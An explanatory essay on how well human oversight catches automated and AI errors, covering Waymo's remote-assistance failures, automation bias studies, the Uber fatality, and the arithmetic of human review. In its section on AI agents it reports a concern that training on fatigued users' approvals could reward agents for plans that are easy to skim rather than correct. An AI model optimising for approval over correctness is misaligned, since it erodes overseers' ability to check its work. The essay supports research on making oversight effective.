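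Finally, nothing caught the wrong answer. Waymo's letter says its cars can reject an agent's advice, citing a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. A car can make that check with its own sensors because the danger is a collision. An answer about whether the signals are on is much harder for a car to check, because it sent the question when its own software was uncertain. Waymo could have required a second agent to agree before the car moved, or programmed the car to keep looking for the stop arms and not pass while it detected any.

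### The federal recall query

The Austin case was one of many. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by December 2025. The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law, but the company refused.

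Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars that December to update software that could let them pass a school bus after slowing or stopping. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked, because most of the known incidents came after that update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo completed the update on 17 November 2025, so the car on East Oltorf Street should have had the new software for eight weeks.

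The recall and the Austin case may involve different weaknesses. Software that recognised buses better would reduce the number of questions sent to remote agents, but would not help if a wrong answer could still let the car proceed. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the other incidents involved an agent. The Senate inquiry asked the companies for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, and Waymo replied that this was confidential business information.

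Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses.

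Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and School Bus Fleet reports that they committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations Austin recorded in the school year. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the totals are little help in judging which is safer. Koopman estimates that Waymo's rate was perhaps ten times worse, but calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure and does not show the calculation.

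### Remote assistance at scale

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Agents wait in a common pool until the software requests help, and return to it after answering. They do not watch the cars, so the first condition on the list depends on the AI. A car that drives between cones without recognising a closure will not request help with it.

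Whether an agent is free in time depends on how often cars need help. Suppose one agent serves 100 cars, and each car needs help for one minute, on average once every two hours. The agent receives about 50 requests an hour and is busy for about 50 minutes of each hour, or 83% of the time. Requests arrive at random, so several often come together, and a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two and a half minutes. A second agent would reduce the wait to about seven seconds.

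Now suppose a power cut knocks out the traffic lights and each car asks for help every ten minutes. The 100 cars would generate 600 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy ten agents fully, so keeping the queue short would take more than ten. If there were only one agent and every car waited in place for an answer, the agent would free one car a minute, and that car would drive for ten minutes before stopping again. About ten cars would be moving at any moment, and the other 90 would be blocking the streets.

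A power cut on 20 December 2025 affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but that they sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and their requests came in "a concentrated spike". The backlog delayed answers and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended its service and told the cars to pull over.

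Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. Each one was sensible alone, but in a larger fleet, a single power cut could leave cars waiting thousands of times for the same few people. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He is right that the company could have foreseen the load, since it knew how many cars it had and what they would do at a dark signal.

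Other conditions also failed that day. The power cut knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and an agent cannot help a car that has no connection. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one might have required moving another first, which is difficult if agents deal with each car separately. Stopping was not always safe for other people. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections, some in the way of emergency vehicles.

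Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they proceed more decisively and ask agents for help less often. This shortens the queue by removing a human check, so it is an improvement only if the cars handle dark signals well by themselves. The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence that they do, but Waymo has not said how many involved an agent.

### What the companies would not disclose

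Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote agents step in, and all seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Waymo argued in its letter that the raw number is not material because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. That is a fair reason not to treat every request as a software failure, but the number still determines how many agents a fleet needs. Without it, nobody outside the company can do the calculation above for a real city. Waymo's published figures give only an upper limit of 1.4 minutes of help per car each hour, which assumes that all 70 agents work without a pause to serve 3,000 cars.

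The inquiry also compared latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. Average one-way latency ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 7.5 metres during the 250 milliseconds that Waymo reports for its agents in the Philippines. This delay would matter a great deal if the agent were steering. When the car drives itself and sends the agent a request for advice, the time the agent takes to read and think matters much more, and Waymo says such requests are not designed to help avoid collisions. A safety case should therefore not count remote agents as protection against sudden hazards.

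Markey's office rightly cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Its report is less convincing when it suggests that a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence may have contributed to the incident, because the agent was in Michigan and the bus was stationary.

Companies differ in what happens when nobody answers. Aurora (2026) says its driverless lorries must remain safe without a response, for example by pulling off the freeway. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, monitors how busy its agents are and reduces the number of available cars if necessary. Tesla lets agents drive a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour. The companies give no test results for these arrangements. After the San Francisco power cut, Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage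 Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require some proof that robotaxis will cope with an earthquake.

### Buying time and improving the view

For drivers inside the car, experiments give a reasonable idea of what helps. Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same studies, which makes it easier to attribute a difference to its cause:

| Change | Average saving | Distance at 30 m/s |
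|---|---|---|
| A warning by sound or vibration instead of a visual one alone | 1.41 s | 42 m |
| No device in the driver's hands | 1.33 s | 40 m |
| Having taken over once before | 1.00 s | 30 m |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 s | 16 m |

The first and last rows are each based on five or fewer studies. The savings cannot simply be added together, because a driver with empty hands and an audible warning may have little left to gain. The evidence that practice helps comes from people who took over twice in the same experiment, so it does not show whether the benefit would last until a real emergency months later.

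A car can also give the driver more time by slowing down when it issues a warning. Suppose the car in the earlier example begins to brake gently at that point, at 3 metres per second squared. It would need 150 metres to stop, so it would still hit the obstacle unless the driver intervened. But the driver could now wait about 4.1 seconds before braking hard, compared with 1.9. That is enough for the average driver in the pooled studies, though not for the slowest. The drawback is a risk of being hit from behind, particularly if the warning is false.

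Liang and colleagues favour time budgets that adapt to the driver. For example, if a camera detected that the driver was looking at a phone, the car would ask for help sooner. Adaptive budgets are promising because a fixed budget will be too short for some drivers and needlessly long for others. But they require the car to predict both the driver's response and its own limits several seconds ahead. Liang and colleagues also say that researchers still need to test how large the buffer should be for different drivers and situations.

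There is much less evidence about remote agents. Asking one question at a time, replaying the last ten seconds of video and requiring two people to agree before a car passes a school bus all seem likely to help. They would be easy to test on recordings of real incidents, which Waymo already uses to train its agents. The company could measure how often agents give a wrong "No" under each design and how much longer they take. A second agent would double the work for school bus requests, so Waymo would also have to check that the queue stayed short during a power cut.

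Some measures avoid the need for a judgement. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have used bus-tracking software to keep its cars away from school buses, or put safety drivers in the cars until the problem was fixed. Buses could also announce their own stops. School Bus Fleet describes a HAAS Alert product that warns approaching drivers when a school bus has stopped. If robotaxis received the same warning, the car and its remote agent would have information that did not depend on the camera. The car would still have to look for the stop arms, because it might receive no warning if the bus had no transmitter or the network was down.

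## How well people catch AI errors, and how far to rely on it

An overseer with a clear signal, enough time and a working control can still fail to catch or correct an error. They may have stopped paying attention, trust the system too much to question it, or lack the skill to put things right. Psychologists studied these problems in pilots and plant operators long before people began overseeing neural networks.

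### Bainbridge's ironies

In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job partly because they think people are unreliable, and then leave people the parts they could not automate. In a chemical plant, for example, a computer runs normal production and an operator takes over when something unusual happens. The operator has to handle the hardest situations, but is out of practice because the computer does the routine work.

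An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and then overcorrects, so the process swings around the target. An expert who spends years watching a computer run the process can end up controlling it like a novice. Such an operator also finds it hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

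An operator who suddenly has to take over from a failed computer also has to act on very little information. People who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator taking over suddenly has no time to do this.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happened on it. Making operators write down the readings does not reliably keep them attentive, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm works better, but somebody still has to notice when it fails.

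Even a perfectly attentive operator has trouble judging whether a computer's decisions are right when the company installed it because it makes better decisions than the operator. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She wanted computers to decide by methods, and at a speed, that operators could follow, even when other methods worked better, but neural networks do not meet that condition.

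She proposed letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practise on simulators. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so the training has to teach general ways of solving problems. When automation is more reliable, operators get less practice at work, so they need more training, which costs more even though it seems less necessary.

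### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means watching a system less carefully because it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. A nurse who stops checking the pumps because they usually work is complacent. A nurse who sees from the chart that a dose looks wrong but gives it anyway because the computer recommended it shows automation bias. An alarm may bring back the first nurse's attention, but it may not help the second, who had already seen the evidence.

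The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured automation bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
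|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the radiologists' mistakes had been independent of the AI's, the radiologists would have been wrong about a fifth of the time in both columns. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The researchers invented the suggestions, so the figures show how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product would mislead them.

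Better AI can make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed job applications with AI help. Recruiters with the better AI read the applications less carefully and did worse than those whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

### The Uber safety driver

Complacency contributed to the 2018 Uber accident in Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a television show was streaming on the safety driver's account throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour.

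She had enough time to prevent the death. Investigators found that she had a clear view of the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, from 350 feet away. At 45 miles an hour, hard braking would have stopped the car in about 95 feet, so she could have taken almost four seconds to react and still avoided a collision. Drivers in the pooled take-over studies needed 2.72 seconds on average.

Nothing in her record at Uber suggested she was careless. She had completed three weeks of training, had never been reprimanded, and had earned a performance reward a few months earlier. She had also driven this route 73 times with the software in control. Each uneventful trip gave her more reason to expect another. The NTSB calls long visual distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency".

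Uber did little to counter this. Its self-driving division had no safety manager whose only job was to assess risks, and no formal safety plan. Managers said they spot-checked video from the cameras facing the operators, but they could not document how often. The company had also switched to one operator per car, so nobody else was there to notice the phone.

The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The companies did not run both systems at once because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize between the systems' commands. But Uber did not fully replace the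 protection it had removed, which left the operator as almost the only safeguard against the failures Uber expected from unfinished software.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failings as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a human-factors website, calls this ranking "highly surprising" given what the investigators had found about the company. The ranking matters for preventing further deaths because replacing the operator would have left the same monotonous job in place. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available while its own software was driving, which helps whether or not anyone is watching.

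### When a good AI gets worse

Tests of automation bias usually mix a few wrong suggestions with right ones. An overseer may also have to notice that a system that used to work has broken. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The physicians received advice that they were told came from an AI that was 96% accurate, but the researchers had set it by hand. The advice was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. As a further clue that something was broken, the pictures of the last ten sounds did not match the audio.

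The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so they caught 58% of its errors. This was far better than following it blindly, but worse than working without it. Half of the physicians gave an answer before seeing the AI's, and these unaided answers were about equally accurate throughout. Only 12.5% of all the physicians mentioned afterwards that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked whether it had changed.

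The physicians also made results worse when the AI was working well. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians 81%, so they must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how many of them caught its single error.

Asking people to form their own view before seeing the AI's advice is a common remedy for automation bias. Some earlier experiments found that it reduces over-reliance, but it did not help here. In the last block, the physicians who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's advice first. With 24 people in each group, chance may explain part of that gap, but the experiment does not support the remedy. Schlicker and colleagues point to the physicians' self-confidence as a possible reason. As the AI got worse, the physicians' confidence in their own first answers fell faster than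 their trust in the AI, although those answers were no less accurate, and many seem to have doubted themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

The experiment was artificial in that the physicians had no patient in front of them and the AI's performance collapsed within 40 cases. A real malfunction might be more gradual, which would probably make it harder to notice. Of the participants counted as physicians, 37.5% were final-year medical students. Experience made no difference to the results, but few participants were heart specialists.

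For this reason, Bainbridge thought automatic systems should "fail obviously". Graceful degradation may suit software, but a person watching a system get slowly worse may never see a clear moment to step in.

### Does working with AI erode skill?

Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system and used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

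The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so something else may have changed between the periods. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of almost 28 years. The doctors may instead have got used to the AI pointing things out and searched less actively on days when it was off. Lost skill and less active searching would both leave patients examined on those days worse off.

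A Norwegian trial found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had AI, but after statistical adjustment they were no better or worse without it than at the start. The result for experienced doctors is compatible with anything from 24% lower odds of finding such a polyp to 12% higher, so it does not rule out a moderate loss. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another study, by Okumura and colleagues, as reassuring.

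The evidence that AI erodes doctors' skill is therefore mixed. These studies also do not test Bainbridge's main concern. A doctor using AI in a colonoscopy still steers the instrument, searches the bowel and removes the growths, and so gets much more practice than an operator who only monitors a plant.

### People and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by about 0.23.

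The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's by 0.54. Cabrera and colleagues found both patterns using the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
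| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is a problem for human oversight because companies have most reason to adopt AI for tasks it does better than people, and those are the tasks where a human reviewer is most likely to make the results less accurate.

Newer AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The combination did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, although those experiments may have differed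 in other ways. The averages mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, and give little information about rare, dangerous errors.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) proves that if a person's errors and an AI's are too closely correlated, no method of combining their answers can beat the better of the two. Automation bias increases this correlation, because a person who follows the AI repeats its mistakes.

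### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors, about the rate in the last block of the heart-sound experiment, and wrongly overrides 3% of the correct outputs. The reviewer fixes 12 errors and misses eight, but also wrongly changes about 29 of the 980 correct outputs, which leaves about 37 errors instead of 20.

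If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils, review reduces the number of errors only if:

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

For this reviewer, the AI has to be wrong more than about 4.8% of the time:

| Errors before review | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 29 | 37 |
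| 48 | 19 | 29 | 48 |
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 67 |
| 200 | 80 | 24 | 104 |

A reviewer who improved results when the AI was poor can therefore make them worse once the AI is better, even if the reviewer is as skilled as before.

Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful, but often they are not. If the AI recommends drug doses, missing an overdose may kill a patient, while wrongly rejecting a good dose may only delay treatment. In the first row of the table, the reviewer prevents 12 of the AI's errors but adds 29 by wrongly overriding it. Review still reduces total harm if each AI error does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a wrong override.

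A hospital can also make wrong overrides less harmful by sending disputed cases to a second reviewer. The first reviewer would dispute about 41 of the 1,000 outputs, so this would add only about 41 checks. If the second reviewer settled 90% of these correctly, about 12 errors would remain among the 1,000 outputs.

Another option is to review only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose an automatic check picks out 100 outputs that contain 15 of the 20 errors. A reviewer who looked only at those would fix nine errors and add two or three, leaving about 14 in total. This would leave fewer errors than reviewing everything and take a tenth of the work.

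### Why AI worked in Swedish breast screening

A large Swedish trial shows how much better people can do when the work is well arranged. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. About 106,000 women were randomly assigned to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists in the usual way or by radiologists with AI support. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though chance could explain that difference. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

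The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images. This directed attention to the women most likely to have cancer, but a radiologist still looked at every image and decided whether to call the woman back. False alarms could then be corrected by further tests before any treatment.

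The radiologists also kept reading mammograms all day, as they were trained to do, which is very different from watching a machine that almost never needs help. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added. It also did not test what would happen if the AI began to malfunction, as in the heart-sound experiment. A hospital could reasonably cite the trial as evidence that this arrangement finds more cancers, but not as evidence that its radiologists would notice a malfunctioning AI.

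### Overseeing AI agents

AI agents carry out long tasks by choosing their own steps and using other software. They often ask for permission before an important step, such as deleting a file or making a payment. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents in this way wears people out.

Agents produce plans and records faster than people can read them. Users who approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming an agent will do what its plan describes. Over time, people who leave the work to agents may lose the knowledge they need to judge it.

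Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that did not exist in the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever looks fluent and confident, training may reward agents for plans that are easy to skim rather than correct, which would make the next version harder to supervise. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and do not show that it has happened.

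They consider three objections:

- **People will adapt**, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also think that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust.
- **Better explanations and records will solve the problem.** They agree that these help, but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation, and that a wrong one can be persuasive.
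- **Better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences cannot be relied on to achieve it if people prefer agreeable answers to accurate ones.

The claim that supervision tires people is strong because it fits decades of research on monitoring. The claim that it damages their abilities has weaker support. It relies partly on users' own reports and on a study of brain activity during essay writing, and the Norwegian colonoscopy trial found no lasting loss of skill. The experiment on heart sounds is also evidence against the proposal to have people record their own view before they see the AI's.

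Most of their other proposals would be useful even if skills do not decay. They suggest limiting what agents may do without permission, so that people receive fewer and more important requests. Companies could also avoid assigning reviews to anyone who benefits from an approval, and could rotate reviewers and enforce breaks rather than rely on people to notice when they are tired.

### How much credit a person can have

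A safety case that relies on a person needs an estimate of how often that person will fail. Engineers produce one using human reliability analysis. They divide the job into steps, start with a basic probability of failure for each step, and adjust it for the conditions in which the step is done.

In SPAR-H, a method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005, the basic probability of misdiagnosing a problem is 1%. A poorly designed display multiplies it by 10 and high stress by 2, so an operator facing both would misdiagnose the problem about 20% of the time. Little training or experience multiplies it by another 10. That would give 200%, so the method applies a correction that keeps the probability below 100%, which gives about 67%. The multipliers are rough judgements, and experts can disagree about which ones apply. But to do the calculation, a company has to state the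 conditions it is assuming, and it can then see which of them would be most worth improving.

Chemical companies often use a simpler rule. In layer of protection analysis, they list the independent safeguards against an accident and multiply their probabilities of failure. They usually assume that an operator responding to an alarm will fail at least one time in ten, however good the operator is. They count the operator as a safeguard only if the alarm does not depend on whatever has failed and the operator has clear instructions, training, and enough time to act.

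With one demand a year, the chemical plant's shutdown system would fail about once in 1,000 years. Adding an operator who fails one time in ten would reduce this to once in 10,000 years. If the operator failed 42% of the time, like the physicians in the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the system and operator together would fail about once in 2,400 years.

People who review AI outputs usually get no alarm when one is wrong, so they may not deserve even the one-in-ten credit. Their errors are also not independent of the AI's. If an AI is wrong on 2% of mammograms and a radiologist is independently wrong on 20%, both will be wrong on 0.4%. But in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists were wrong on about 80% of the cases where the AI was wrong. At that rate, both would be wrong on 1.6%, four times as many.

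SPAR-H has a formula for people whose failures are linked. If the second person would fail with probability *p* on their own and the link is strong, they fail with probability (1 + *p*)/2 once the first has failed. For *p* = 0.2, this gives 60%. Although the formula was made for two people, it comes close to the 55% failure rate of the very experienced radiologists, but it underestimates the rate for the inexperienced ones.

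### Last safeguard, false comfort or testable barrier

Many people regard human oversight as a necessary last safeguard because nobody can foresee everything an AI system will do. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that developers cannot test every sequence of steps an agent might take, so somebody has to judge its actions as they happen. The heart-sound experiment offers some support for this view. The physicians did not fully make up for the failing AI, but in the last block they rejected more than half of its wrong advice, which no automatic step in that setup would have done.

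Green, who reviewed 41 oversight policies in 2022, sees human oversight as false comfort, because a company or government may adopt a flawed system it would otherwise reject if a person is there to correct it. The Uber case fits this description well, since Uber accepted that its software would fail, removed another safeguard, and relied on somebody whose attention it hardly checked. Green would still accept human oversight, but he wants organisations to produce evidence that their form of it works before they adopt an AI system.

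That demand leads to testing a person like any other barrier. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors among an AI's outputs to see whether reviewers catch them. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, wants companies to do this routinely and to set thresholds at which the AI must defer. By the 3/*n* rule, if a reviewer caught 30 planted errors in a row, the result would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that they miss no more than 10%. If they missed one, the test would need about 47 planted errors to support the same claim.

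Testing people is harder than testing a valve. Planted errors need to resemble the AI's own but may be much less convincing. Reviewers may be more alert while they know a test is running, and someone has to remove every planted error before it can reach a patient. Bainbridge also warned against adding artificial computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system. Planting only a few errors and revealing them soon afterwards should do less damage to trust, but this needs checking. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may misuse the results to judge individual employees.

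Despite these difficulties, testing is the best of the three approaches for deciding how much credit to give. It can show whether a particular reviewer is a good safeguard. People who see only false comfort in review would overlook the good reviewers, and those who insist on a last safeguard might not want to know about the poor ones. A hospital should also measure how often reviewers reject correct outputs, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

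The hospital also needs a separate way to detect a failing AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers watch for changes across many patients, which an individual doctor cannot see. If a model normally flags 20% of heart sounds as abnormal and starts flagging 35%, a simple program can raise an alarm. This would not catch a model that made more mistakes while flagging the same percentage, so somebody would still have to check a sample of its results against reliable diagnoses.

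Some valuable human contributions will never be quantified. A nurse may notice that a patient looks ill in a way that no sensor measures, or an operator may smell a leak. A company should keep people in a position to notice such problems, but should not reduce other safeguards on the assumption that they will.

The credit claimed for human review affects how good the AI has to be. Suppose a hospital will accept one dangerous discharge summary in 10,000 reaching a family doctor. If its reviewers miss 10% of dangerous errors, the model can make a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 summaries, and 3,000 trials without one would support that rate. If they miss 40%, the model can make one in only every 4,000 summaries, and the hospital would need 12,000 such trials.
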